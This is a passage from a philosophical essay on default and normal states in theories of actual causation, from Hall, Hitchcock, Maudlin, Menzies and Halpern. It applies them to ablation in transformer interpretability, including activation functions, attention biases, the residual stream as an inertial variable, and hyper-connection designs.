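Hall gives three reasons why defaults cause little trouble in neuron diagrams. It is clear what the default is, the default doesn't depend on the neuron's setting or history, and there are few ways to deviate from it.

Outside the diagrams, the default can depend heavily on the setting. Hall's example is a rock in a sealed room. If we remove the rock, what should replace it depends on the context, not on anything about the rock itself. In an ordinary room we would say air, although the rock would be just as absent if a rock-shaped vacuum replaced it. If someone had already pumped all the air out of the room, we would say a vacuum.

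The default value of one of Hitchcock's inertial variables, such as velocity, depends on the variable's history, so two identical particles in identical surroundings can have different defaults. A neuron in a neuron diagram, however, returns to silence when its inputs stop, whatever it was doing before.

The number of possible deviations matters when we imagine something not being in its default state. If we ask what would have happened had a silent neuron not been silent, we know to imagine it firing. Gallow contrasts this with Ali, who is just standing about. If we try to suppose that Ali is not just standing about, no particular alternative comes to mind. He could be singing, running or throwing a rock, and each would have different effects. An activation in an artificial network is more like Ali than like a neuron in a neuron diagram in this respect, because it has a vast number of possible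 values.

### Inert states in the Game of Life

In a footnote, Hall suggests a test that does not mention causation. It concerns the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells, each either occupied or empty. At each step, all the cells update at once. An empty cell becomes occupied if exactly three of its eight neighbors are occupied. An occupied cell stays occupied if two or three of its neighbors are occupied, and otherwise becomes empty.

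A state is inert if it persists when every cell has it. The empty state is inert because no cell in an empty grid has three occupied neighbors, so every cell stays empty. The occupied state is not inert because every cell in a fully occupied grid has eight occupied neighbors, so the whole grid becomes empty on the next step.

Asking what a cell does when all its neighbors are empty would have given the same answer, but only if we assumed that empty neighbors don't act on the cell. The persistence test instead treats the two states alike and uses only the rules to distinguish them. We can therefore apply it to any system that has known rules and parts with comparable states, and a transformer may be one such system.

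Maudlin uses the Game of Life for the opposite purpose, as an example of a world whose basic laws are not quasi-Newtonian. He says an occupied cell has no natural tendency either to stay occupied or to become empty. This is compatible with Hall's test. Maudlin asks whether the rules divide into one part for undisturbed cells and another for disturbances, and Conway's rules do not. Hall's test requires only that a state persist when the whole system is in it. A system can pass this test even if its causes are harder to find than those among colliding particles.

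Maudlin does think there are causes in the Game of Life, but they are large. On his view, the cause of a cell's being occupied is the complete pattern of the three-by-three block around it a moment earlier. Two moments earlier, it is the pattern of a five-by-five block, and ten moments earlier, that of a 21-by-21 block of 441 cells. Citing such a cause doesn't identify any one cell as responsible.

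We can know every counterfactual and still fail to single out a cause. A three-by-three block of cells, each occupied or empty, has 512 possible patterns. Maudlin imagines a world where a coin toss for each pattern decided whether the central cell would be occupied next. Some pairs of patterns will differ in only one cell and still lead to the same result. If one of these patterns occurs with that cell occupied, we may be unable to say whether its being occupied is part of the cause of what happens next.

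One side can say no, because the result would have been the same if the cell had been empty. The other side can reply that the laws of this world connect complete patterns to results, so the second pattern would have been a different cause of the same effect, like a backup assassin. Maudlin expects the second side to win if nobody can find simpler rules that cover many patterns at once. But his main point is that the two sides disagree about the cause even though they agree about what would have happened in every case. He concludes that causes depend on the laws and are not determined by the counterfactuals alone.

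The persistence test doesn't always give a single answer in worlds of this kind. Its result depends on only two of the 512 coin tosses, those for the completely empty block and the completely occupied block. Both states persist in a quarter of these worlds and neither does in another quarter, so only half have exactly one inert state.

### A world with four colors and no default

Hall's example of a system without defaults is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life. Each cell has one of four colors at any moment, and rules determine its next color from the colors around it. None of the colors is inert, unlike the empty state in the Game of Life, which a cell has when nothing is going on.

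To evaluate "if this cell had not been red" in Hall's automaton, we have to work out what would have followed from each of the other colors the cell could have been. Neuron diagrams don't have this problem, because "if this neuron had not fired" specifies a single alternative.

We can see what this involves with a very simple rule. Suppose the cells form a row, the colors are red, green, blue and yellow, and each cell's next color depends only on the present color of the cell to its left:

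red → green
green → yellow
blue → green
yellow → red

A row that is all red turns green, an all-green row turns yellow, an all-yellow row turns red, and an all-blue row turns green. No color persists, so none is inert by Hall's test.

Suppose that a cell is red, and that a moment later the cell to its right is green. Did the first cell's being red cause the second to be green? If the first had been green, the second would have turned yellow, and if the first had been yellow, the second would have turned red. But if the first had been blue, the second would still have turned green.

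A default color for the first cell would settle whether its being red made a difference. If the default were blue, the red would have made no difference, because the second cell would have been green anyway. If the default were green or yellow, the red would have made a difference. We know what follows from each of the four colors, but the rule gives no reason to prefer one of these answers. We can only make the comparison explicit, and say that the second cell is green because the first was red rather than yellow, but not because it was red rather than blue.

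We also can't avoid the problem by averaging or voting. If we count the red as a cause because most of the alternatives lead to a different result, we give each color equal weight, which the rule doesn't require either. Researchers who resample a network component's activation from many other inputs similarly have to choose which inputs to draw from.

Without a default, Hall's definition also amounts to only counterfactual dependence, the simple theory that fails in cases of preemption. A reduction gives every variable either its actual value or a default, so if no color is a default, the only reduction is the actual situation. We could show that C was a cause in the neuron diagram by silencing A, but we can't silence a cell in the automaton. We can only give it another color, and that color will have effects of its own.

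## Menzies on the normal working of a system

Hall's four-color automaton works in a regular way, though it has no state that means "nothing is happening". Menzies builds his account on regularities of this kind. For him, a cause makes a difference to how a system would normally have developed, whether or not the system was at rest.

In "Difference-Making in Context" (2004), Menzies considers a man who smokes for years and develops lung cancer. The man would not have developed it if he had never smoked, if he had no lungs, or if he had never existed. The cancer therefore counterfactually depends on his smoking, his lungs and his existence, yet only the smoking seems to be a cause.

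J. L. Mackie had described a cause as what makes the difference against some background, which he called a causal field. Menzies tries to specify this background.

### A kind of system and its laws

For Menzies, a causal claim is true or false relative to a kind of system, K, and the laws that govern systems of that kind, L. Together they fix a normal course of events. We start with the system's actual initial state and let it develop according to L, without interference from outside. An event C then makes a difference to an event E, relative to K and L, if and only if both of these hold:

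if C had happened, E would have happened
if C had not happened, E would not have happened

In the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis proposed in 1973, the first condition is automatically true whenever C and E both happened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, Lewis evaluates such conditionals by looking at the possible situations that most resemble the actual one, and nothing resembles the actual situation more than itself. Menzies instead looks at the situations that stay closest to the normal course, which may not include the actual one.

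In the smoker's case, K is a human being and L describes how human bodies develop. In the normal course, the man breathes clean air and stays healthy. If we add years of smoking and keep everything else normal, he develops cancer (ignoring chance). If we leave the smoking out, he does not. Both conditions hold, so the smoking makes a difference. We can't make the same comparison for his lungs, because every system of kind K has them.

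An example from Hart and Honoré shows why the first condition matters. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife says the parsnips caused it, while his doctor says the ulcer did. We can take the wife's K to be a man with this ulcer, who normally avoids parsnips and feels fine. He gets indigestion only if he eats parsnips, so the parsnips make a difference. The ulcer is part of K, as the lungs were.

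The doctor's K is a human being, whose stomach is normally healthy. Adding parsnips to the normal course does not lead to indigestion, because a healthy stomach digests them, so the first condition fails and the parsnips do not make a difference. The ulcer does make a difference, because an ordinary diet includes food that upsets an ulcerated stomach but not a healthy one. Under Lewis's rule, the parsnips would also have passed the doctor's test, because the man did eat them and did get indigestion.

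These two conditions do not solve preemption. Suppose Assassin poisons Victim's coffee while Backup stands by, and let K be a human being going about an ordinary day. Assassin's act makes a difference, because there is no Backup in the normal course. But Backup's standing by also makes a difference. If we add only Backup to the normal course, Assassin does nothing, so Backup poisons the coffee and Victim dies. In the actual case Backup never touched the coffee, so we need some further link between a cause and its effect.

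Menzies had proposed such a link in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined causation as whatever relation fits our commonplace beliefs about it. Two of these beliefs are that causation usually comes with counterfactual dependence and that it is intrinsic, meaning it depends only on the two events and what happens between them. A physical process connects Assassin's act to the death, but no such process runs from Backup.

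Lewis objected that some causes have no process connecting them to their effects. Suppose billiard ball 1 collides with ball 2, which stops it from hitting ball 3, and ball 3 goes on to hit ball 4. The first collision seems to be a cause of the second, although much of the space between them is empty. If some other obstacle had also been in ball 1's way, the second collision would not have depended on the first.

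### A beating heart

A heart needs oxygen from the blood and electrical signals to keep beating, and it would soon stop if nothing acted on it. Hall's nothing-acting test, applied to the heart alone, therefore seems to make stillness the default. If K is a heart in a living body, however, the normal course is a steady beat, and stopping is the departure that needs a cause.

Menzies can also easily handle the pendulum and the living person, which were counterexamples to Hall's attempts to state the test without mentioning causation. A pendulum hangs from something and is subject to gravity, and a person has air to breathe, because these conditions are part of being a system of the relevant kind.

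But we now have to decide what belongs to the system and what interferes with it. Suppose a patient's heart beats only because of an implanted pacemaker, and the patient dies when the device fails. If K includes a working pacemaker, the failure is a departure from the normal course and makes a difference to whether the patient lives. If K is a diseased heart without a pacemaker, the normal course is for the heart to stop, and the device was interfering with that course until it failed. So we can agree about the physiology and still disagree about which course was normal.

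### Three senses of "normal"

"Normal" can mean frequent, required by a rule, or proper to a system's function. These senses are easy to confuse because they usually go together. Suppose smoke fills a kitchen, the alarm stays silent and a fire spreads. If most alarms in the building have flat batteries, silence is normal in the sense of being frequent. But it is abnormal for the alarm's function, which is to warn people. And if the landlord has ordered everyone to disconnect the alarms while painters are at work, the rule requires silence, even though a disconnected alarm cannot warn anyone.

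Whether "normal" means frequent or in keeping with a rule affects what counts as a cause. Suppose flowers die in hot weather after a neighbor fails to water them. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbor's inaction was a cause. Neighbors rarely water each other's flowers, so if "normal" means frequent, the inaction is normal and only the weather is abnormal. If the neighbor had promised to water them, the inaction breaks a rule and looks much more like a cause. Experiments reported by Joshua Knobe and others suggest that people are more likely to call an action a cause if it violates a moral or social norm.

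Menzies's normal course is often close to what is normal in the functional sense, as with the heart. But the account also applies to systems that have no function, such as the solar system.

It is not obvious which sense of "normal" could apply to a neuron in a transformer. Frequency is the easiest to apply, since we can record the neuron's activation on many texts. The neuron has no rule it ought to obey, and nobody designed it for a particular job, although training adjusted its weights to reduce the network's errors. If we treat training as comparable to natural selection, we might say that the neuron has a function. But we would have to discover that function before we could say which activations were normal, and researchers often ablate a component to find out what its function is.

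### Who chooses the kind of system

Menzies answers that the context of the inquiry fixes K. The wife wants to know what her husband should avoid at dinner, and the doctor wants to know how he differs from healthy people. Once K is fixed, how such systems develop and whether an event made a difference are matters of fact. *Causation in context* (Menzies 2007) again treats causal claims as relative to context.

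The drawback is that there may be no answer to what really caused the indigestion. The wife and the doctor can both be right, and nothing about the stomach or the laws of digestion gives a reason to choose one K over the other.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept a similar drawback. They point out that after a serious traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the nearby pub, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. They find all four answers reasonable, but they also require people to justify their models, as a lawyer who blames faulty brakes would have to do in court.

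Fischer (2021) argues in *Actual Causation* that defaults make this kind of disagreement easier to understand. People may disagree about the causal structure, a factual matter, or about which possibilities are relevant, a normative one. The wife and the doctor disagree only about relevance, since both know that parsnips upset an ulcerated stomach. A model that lists its defaults separately from its equations shows where people disagree.

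We can apply Menzies's definition to a transformer, but we have to choose K ourselves, because the equations are the same whether the network is reading prose or code. K could be this network reading English prose, the same network reading computer code, or the network as it was before training. The choice matters because an activation that is normal for code might be very unusual for prose. Once we have chosen K, one candidate for normal working is the average activation over texts of that kind, which is the value mean ablation inserts.

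### Ranking whole situations

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a more general way to use normality, which Halpern had developed in 2008. They rank whole situations from more to less normal instead of giving each variable a default.

They begin with a definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Like the active path test, it checks whether one event depends on another while we hold other variables fixed, but it sometimes lets us fix those variables at values they did not actually have. Each such choice of values is a contingency. The ranking adds the restriction that a contingency can show that something is a cause only if the contingency is at least as normal as the actual situation.

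In one of their examples, someone usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad, and this person gets home at 6:10. This person would have been home by 6:00 with ordinary traffic, or by leaving at 5:20 even in the bad traffic. But ordinary traffic is more normal than what happened, while leaving at 5:20 is less normal, so only the traffic counts as a cause of being late.

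The ranking can also distinguish Early Preemption from the staged rescue, even though the two cases have matching equations. Suppose we call one situation at least as normal as another if no variable has a deviant value in the first but a default value in the second.

| | What happened | Alternative that would reveal a cause | At least as normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early Preemption** | Assassin poisons the coffee, Backup does not, Victim dies | Nobody poisons the coffee, Victim lives | Yes |
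| **Staged rescue** | Assistant adds the antidote, buddy adds poison, Victim lives | No antidote, buddy adds poison, Victim dies | No, because Victim's death is deviant |

The poisoning in Early Preemption is therefore a cause of death, and the antidote in the staged rescue is not a cause of survival. These are the results most people want.

A ranking of situations can also reflect which combinations of values are normal. A car's headlights are normally on at night and off at noon, so no single default for the headlights is right for both. Fischer similarly distinguishes how normal an event is by itself from how willing we are to consider it given that certain other events occur.

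### Quantities that vary by degrees

Rankings are especially useful for quantities with many values. Dividing heart rates into default and deviant would require a cutoff, and a difference of one beat per minute could then change what counts as a cause. We can rank heart rates without a cutoff. For an adult at rest, 80 beats per minute is more normal than 110, which is more normal than 180.

Suppose a resting patient's heart races at 180 beats per minute and the patient faints. The patient would have stayed conscious at 80 but would still have fainted at 170. Both rates are more normal than 180, so the ranking allows us to consider both. The definition requires only one suitable alternative that changes the outcome, so the racing heart is a cause. But the ranking only limits the alternatives, and a researcher who ablates a component has to choose a particular value to insert.

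A difficulty also arises at the normal end of the scale. Suppose the patient's heart beats at the most normal rate, and nothing else in the situation could become more normal to compensate for a change in that rate. Every other rate is then less normal, so we can't use any of them to show that the actual rate is a cause of the patient's being conscious. The same is true of the neuron that always outputs 5, if we rank activations by frequency. However much the neuron adds to the score, we can't show its contribution by comparing 5 with another value, because every other value is less normal.

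To rank situations by normality, we need to choose a sense of "normal" and, if we choose frequency, a set of cases to count. We also need to decide how to compare a situation that is more normal in one respect with one that is more normal in another. In the staged rescue, for example, we could count deviant values. The actual situation has two (the antidote and the poison), and so does the alternative (the poison and the death). The two situations are then equally normal, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival after all, even though the equations and the list of defaults haven't changed.

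### Nappo's criticism

In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) argues that normality rankings fail to solve the problem of matching equations, which was the main reason for introducing them. He objects that rankings make the theory unclear, are open to counterexamples, and predict conflicting intuitions in cases where our judgments are firm.

Such a conflict might arise in a court where poisoning is routine. Most cups of wine contain poison, although the law forbids it, and a guest drinks a poisoned cup and dies. If we rank by frequency, an unpoisoned cup is less normal than what happened, so it can't show that the poison was a cause. It can if we rank by what the law requires. The theory therefore seems to predict that we will be torn over whether the poison was a cause, but nobody would hesitate to say that it killed the guest. A defender could reply that the legal sense of "normal"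 is the right one here, but would need a reason other than our judgment that the poison was the cause.

Nappo thinks the problem lies in the approach itself, not just in the details of the ranking. He describes its supporters as trying to model when competent speakers agree and disagree, rather than to list the exact conditions under which one event causes another. They attribute disagreement to differences in the variables and rankings that people use. Nappo replies that there are deeper facts about this agreement and disagreement than such a theory can capture. He concludes that no theory of this type can give a complete account of claims about particular causes, though he allows that causal models may still be useful for representing causal structure.

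### Causes of a network's predictions

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (August 2026), Strobel, Azeem and Leue apply Halpern's work to neural networks without using normality. They look for the causes of a prediction among the network's input features, not its internal activations. Each feature is either 0 or 1. A separate causal model describes how the features affect each other, and the network computes a score from them.

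Strobel and colleagues use the running example of a bank whose network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network gives a score of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. To test whether a set of features caused this result, they flip each feature in the set to its opposite. They can hold some of the other features at their actual values and let the rest follow their equations. The set is a cause if the score falls below 0.5 and no smaller part of the set would have been enough.

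Holding features fixed can matter a lot. Given the equations and this applicant's background factors, adding a guarantor changes "unsecured exposure" from 0 to 1. We can hold it at 0 to see what the guarantor does without that side effect.

In a case study of a US food assistance program, Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Judged by their causal model, 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. The equations for the features thus keep many unrealistic combinations out of the comparison, which is part of what we might want from a normality ranking. But they describe how features affect each other and don't specify which values are normal.

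Their definition of a cause, a later version of Halpern and Pearl's, includes neither defaults nor a ranking, so it still gives matching verdicts for cases with matching equations. Like the active path test, it counts the antidote in the staged rescue as a cause of survival. The method avoids choosing a replacement value only because each feature has exactly two values, so "has a guarantor" can only be replaced by "has no guarantor". An activation of 3.7 could be replaced by many other values, so one would have to be chosen.

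## What a network's equations single out as an off state

A network's equations may single out one of the many values that could replace an activation as its off state. This could be the value at which the component adds nothing to the residual stream, or the value the component takes when nothing acts on it. A neuron in a neuron diagram fits both descriptions when it isn't firing, but for a network component the two descriptions can fit different values, or none.

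The verdicts below on neurons, heads and streams are our own derivations, which we get by putting the network's equations into the philosophers' definitions.

### Units that can add exactly nothing

The nearest thing to a switch in an ordinary MLP is a ReLU unit, a neuron whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(z) = max(0, z)

Here z is the neuron's total input, u · n + c. If z is −0.2, −2 or −20, the activation is 0 and so is the write, 0 × w. A ReLU unit with a negative input therefore adds nothing to the stream, and small changes upstream don't affect this.

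But zero isn't always the value the neuron has when nothing acts on it. If "nothing acts on it" means that its input is a vector of zeros, then z equals the bias c. When c is −1, the activation is 0. When c is 0.5, the activation is 0.5, so Hall's test makes 0.5 the default. If we insist that the default is 0, the neuron violates Hitchcock's principle that a deviant value needs a deviant parent. It is then like the lamp that lights up while its switch is off, with the bias as the other source of power.

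The idea of a self-sustaining state doesn't help here, because a neuron has no state to sustain. Its activation at one token position is not an input to its activation at the next.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains something even more like a switch. It replaces the MLP with several separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and selects a few. The layer's write is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. The other experts contribute exactly zero, and the computer normally doesn't run them. This is why such layers can make a model much larger without a proportional increase in computation, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *mHC*.

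Each expert has an off state, but the router does not. Like the selector on the two-bulb lamp, which always sends the power somewhere, the router always selects some experts. Suppose it always selects two out of eight, and for some token it selects experts 3 and 7, with expert 5 the runner-up. The question "What if expert 3 had been off?" could mean that we replace expert 3's output with zero, or that the router doesn't select expert 3 and selects expert 5 instead. If expert 5 would have led to the same answer, the answer doesn't depend on the selection of expert 3, just as Victim's death doesn't depend on Assassin when Backup is waiting.

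### Curves without a flat region

Many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^−z), which also rises from 0 to 1 as z increases.

| Total input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
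| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

As the input z falls below zero, GELU dips to a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and SiLU to about −0.28 near z = −1.28. As z falls further, both rise back towards zero without reaching it. So a GELU neuron whose input is −1 is not off, because it still adds a small negative multiple of its output vector.

These curves are exactly zero only at z = 0, where the neuron is quite responsive. Both have a slope of one half there, so raising z by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.05. GELU is level only at the bottom of its dip, where the activation is −0.17. If we called every activation between −0.2 and 0.2 off, we would be choosing the cutoff ourselves.

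The dip also creates a problem for Gallow's ranking of values from most to least default. In a self-sustained network, moving a variable's parents towards their defaults never moves the variable away from its default. Suppose zero is the most default value of both z and the activation. Moving z from −4 to −1 brings it closer to its default but moves a GELU activation from −0.0001 to −0.16, further from its default. A ReLU activation stays at 0. So Gallow's guarantee that causation and dependence coincide applies to the step from z to the activation in a ReLU unit, but not in a GELU or SiLU unit with a negative input.

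Some models use a gated format, which Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) describe in *SliceGPT*. For each neuron, the network computes a second number from the stream and multiplies it by the output of the curve, so the activation is zero if either factor is zero. This gives the neuron another way to be off, but again only at an exact value, because moving the second number slightly away from zero generally makes the activation nonzero too.

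Attention heads are further from having an off state. A head's attention weights sum to one, so they can't all be zero. The head writes zero only if the vectors it averages are all zero or cancel out, or if the matrices applied afterward map that average to zero.

A bias can make even that unlikely. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives equations for attention that include a bias on the vectors a head averages, usually called values. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions with values 2 and −1, and that the bias is 5. The average is

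0.7 × (2 + 5) + 0.3 × (−1 + 5) = 1.1 + 5 = 6.1

Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output includes the full 5 whichever positions the head attends to. The output therefore has a constant part and a part that varies with the text. Replacing the whole output with zero removes both.

### Moving the zero point

We could write the same head without its constant by moving the 5 into a bias that the network adds later. The head's output would then be 1.1, and replacing it with zero would remove only the varying part. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that Wang and colleagues called the zero point of an activation arbitrary in an earlier paper.

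Suppose part of a network computes a number h and answers "yes" if 2h − 5 is above 0. On the current text h is 3.1, and its average over many texts is 3.

h = 3.1: 2h − 5 = 1.2, so "yes"
h = 0: 2h − 5 = −5, so "no"

Now we describe the same quantity by its difference from the average, g = h − 3. Since h = g + 3, the condition 2h − 5 > 0 becomes 2g + 1 > 0.

g = 0.1: 2g + 1 = 1.2, so "yes"
g = 0: 2g + 1 = 1, so "yes"

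Both versions give the same answer to every text, but setting h to 0 flips the answer and setting g to 0 doesn't. Setting g to 0 is the same as setting h to 3, so zero ablation in one version is mean ablation in the other.

Suppose 0 is the default value of h and of g, and "no" is the default answer. When h is 0, the answer is "no", so the network connecting h to the answer is self-contained. Since the answer also depends on h, Hitchcock's principle TC implies that h's being 3.1 caused the "yes". When g is 0, the bias of +1 is enough to produce a "yes", which is deviant, so the network connecting g to the answer is not self-contained and TC does not apply. The answer does depend on g, because a value of −1 would have changed it, but this dependence is parasitic.

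Hall's definition counts h as a cause too. Whether it counts g as a cause depends on how we treat the bias. If the +1 is a fixed part of the equation, we can't remove it, and the answer is "yes" with or without g, so g is not a cause. If the bias is a variable whose default is 0, we can remove it. The remaining term, 2g, is 0.2, which still gives "yes", but removing g as well gives "no". So g is now a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the bias, just as the two assassins are both causes when each adds a lethal dose.

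The computer stores h, not g, so only the description in terms of h fits the real network. But this is a weak reason to treat zero as the off state, because a network that stored g would need only a different bias to produce the same outputs.

The reply is better for a ReLU unit. Subtracting 3 from a ReLU activation gives max(0, z) − 3, which is no longer a ReLU. The flat part of the curve moves from 0 to −3, but we can still identify it because the unit has that value over a whole range of inputs. So a ReLU unit has a special value wherever we put the zero point, unlike a quantity such as h, which can rise and fall freely.

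Flatness alone doesn't show that this value means "off", though. The sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), flattens as its output approaches either 0 or 1. To call one end off and the other on, we also have to look at how the unit affects what is downstream of it.

### The residual stream as an inertial variable

Let x be the stream before a layer and F(x) the total of that layer's writes. The layer computes

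new x = x + F(x)

If F(x) is zero, x stays as it was. Xie and colleagues call this property identity mapping. When they apply the equation across many layers, the later stream equals the earlier one, unmodified, plus the sum of the writes in between. They care about the property because it keeps large networks stable during training.

It also makes the stream an inertial variable in Hitchcock's sense, if we let layers take the place of moments in time:

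default of x after a layer = x before the layer

The write, F(x), plays the role of force in Newton's laws, and its default is zero. The equation has the two parts of what Maudlin calls a quasi-Newtonian law, with x as the undisturbed course and F(x) as the disturbance.

This gives zero a better claim to be the default of a write than it had to be the default of h. Suppose we measure the stream from a new origin by subtracting the same vector m at every layer. The stream's value changes, but the write is a difference between two stream values, and that stays the same:

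(new x − m) − (x − m) = new x − x

The problem returns if we subtract a different vector at each layer, such as the average stream at that depth, because the average write then becomes the new zero. But this description needs an extra write at each layer to make up for the moving origin, just as a passenger who treats an accelerating car as being at rest has to suppose that a force is pushing everything in it backwards. The plain description needs no extra write, which is some reason to prefer it.

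For a single write, the inertial default gives a sensible result. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 7, a head adds 2, and the coordinate becomes 9. If the head had written 0, the coordinate would have stayed at 7, its default. The network connecting the write to the resulting stream is self-contained, so TC implies that the head's write caused the coordinate to be 9. If the stream's default were 0 instead, 7 would be deviant and TC would not apply.

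We still can't use TC to determine whether the head caused the neural network's answer. The causal network connecting the head to the answer includes later neurons, which read the stream. If the head writes nothing, the stream keeps its earlier value, but a neuron that reads this value will usually have a non-zero activation. The neuron then has a deviant value while its parent in the causal network has a default value, so the causal network isn't self-contained.

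Hall's definition has a different difficulty, because whether a component is a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a coordinate starts at 0, head A adds 2, head B adds 3, and the answer is "yes" if the total is above 1. Either head alone would have been enough. If the model contains only the two writes and the answer, we can remove B and show that the answer then depends on A, or remove A and show that it depends on B, so both are causes. But if we include the total as a variable with default 0, removing B changes it from 5 to 2, and removing A changes it from 5 to 3. Neither new value is the total's actual value or its default, so neither variant is a reduction, and neither head is a cause.

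Treating the stream as inertial only partly fixes this. Suppose the model records the total after each addition, with A's first. If we remove B, the total stays at 2, which is now its default, so we have a reduction in which the answer depends on A. If we remove A instead, the total goes from 0 to 3 when B writes, and 3 is neither its actual value of 5 nor its default of 0. So A is a cause and B isn't, although B wrote more. The order is at least real when the heads are in different layers, but when they are in the same layer, the network adds their writes together, and the equations give no reason to put A first.

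The analogy with Newton is also doubtful for a deeper reason. A particle can drift for a long time without any force acting on it, but the residual stream passes through every layer, and each layer computes its write from the stream itself. We might therefore count the layers as part of the system, as we count gravity as part of a pendulum system. If Menzies's K is the whole network, the stream normally changes at every layer, and a write of zero is a deviation from that normal behavior.

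Setting every write and bias to zero shows how far such a departure goes. The embedding then reaches the end of the network unchanged, so the scores depend only on the latest token (and its position, if the embedding includes that). The network would predict the same next word after "she poured the coffee into the" as after any other text of equal length that ends in "the".

### Designs that change what persists

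Whether the stream is exactly inertial depends on where the network normalizes it. We have so far assumed the arrangement that *QuaRot* (2024) calls "pre-norm", in which the components read a normalized copy of the stream and normalization leaves the stream itself unchanged. Xie and colleagues describe this design as widely adopted.

The algorithm that Ashkboos and colleagues print for a transformer has a different form. It adds the write and then normalizes the stream:

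new x = norm(x + F(x))

If the normalization only divides a vector by its length, a zero write leaves a stream of length 1 unchanged. But many normalization steps also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Suppose a two-coordinate stream is (0.6, 0.8) and the scales are 2 and 1. With no write, the stream becomes (1.2, 0.8) after one layer and about (1.66, 0.55) after a second layer with the same scales, drifting towards the first coordinate. We can still define the default as norm(x), but it is no longer the earlier value. The stream is more like one of Maudlin's imaginary particles, which change their motion even when undisturbed.

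Recent designs alter the addition itself. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, and learned matrices mix them at each layer. Leaving out the details of reading and writing, the update is

new streams = mixing matrix × streams + writes

When nothing is written to the streams, each one still becomes a blend of all of them. In the original version, nothing limits this mixing, so a signal can grow or shrink as it passes through the layers. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the combined mixing in a model with 27 billion parameters could amplify signals by a factor of up to about 3,000. The factor would be 1 if the mixing left signals unchanged. Yet the mixing is also the most useful part of the design. In a preliminary experiment, it accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement in the model's loss, a measure of prediction error.

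Their own version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, allows only mixing matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column sums to one. This keeps the average across the streams constant. Suppose two streams hold 10 and 2 in some coordinate, and at each layer each stream keeps three quarters of its value and takes a quarter of the other's:

10 and 2 → 8 and 4 → 7 and 5

If nothing writes to the two streams, their values approach each other while their average stays at 6. The average is therefore inertial, although neither stream is. The mixing matrices also depend partly on the current contents of the streams, so the way the values change without any writes can differ from one text to another.

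*Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a modified, four-stream form of this design. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) includes a variant that keeps the parallel streams but replaces the mixing with identity transitions, which would make each stream inertial again. These differences matter when studying a component by removing its write. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and don't carry over directly to several.

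### A stream of zeros

A state passes Hall's persistence test if it lasts when every part of a system is in that state, as the empty state does in the Game of Life. We can apply the test to a transformer by setting the residual stream to zero at every token position.

In a network without biases that uses RMSNorm, if the residual stream is zero at every position, each layer adds nothing to it and it stays zero. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, and implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so for a vector of zeros the result is zero. Each attention head then averages vectors of zeros and outputs zero. Every neuron's total input is zero, and ReLU, GELU and SiLU all turn zero into zero. If the layer has experts, they all output zero, whichever ones the router selects.

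Every token ends up with a score of zero, so all tokens are equally probable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has a probability of 1 in 50,000. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so the loss here is about 10.8 nats, whatever the text. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of about 2.3 nats.

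Zero passes the test whatever the weights are. Another vector could pass only if the writes at every layer happened to sum to zero. Hyper-connections don't change this result, because mixing streams that are all zero gives zero. A state can therefore be inert in Hall's sense even when the streams are not inertial in Hitchcock's.

This result holds only if the network has no biases. LayerNorm, an older normalization step, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned scales and adds a learned offset, as Ashkboos and colleagues describe. If the stream is zero, the components receive the offset as input. Suppose the offset is (0.5, 0) and a ReLU unit with no bias has input weights of 2 and 0. Its activation is 1 even though the stream is zero, so it adds its full output vector to the stream, which is then no longer zero after that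 layer unless another output cancels this one. Biases inside the MLPs and attention heads have the same effect. Such a network may have no inert state, like Hall's four-color automaton.

Even where zero persists, it is easily disturbed. In the Game of Life, a single occupied cell in an empty grid disappears at the next step, but in a transformer, a small disturbance stays in the stream and normalization magnifies it. For example, if every coordinate of the stream is 0.01 and RMSNorm adds one millionth to the mean square, the components receive values of about 0.995, almost the same as if every coordinate were 10.

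An inert state of the whole network also probably doesn't give us a default for each part. If zero is the default of every variable, the bias-free network as a whole obeys Hitchcock's principle, since zeros produce only zeros. But to judge one head, we have to leave the other writes at their actual values. When the head writes zero, the stream still holds those other writes, which are deviant by this standard. So the network connecting the head to the answer isn't self-contained, and TC again doesn't apply. The zero state also isn't normal in Menzies's sense, since the stream starts with an embedding and never gets near zero when the network reads ordinary text.

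### Shifting and rotating the stream

We moved the zero point of h by changing a bias. Moving the zero point of the whole stream is harder, because normalization measures length from zero. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm gives the same output if we multiply its input by a positive number, but shifting the input can change the output.

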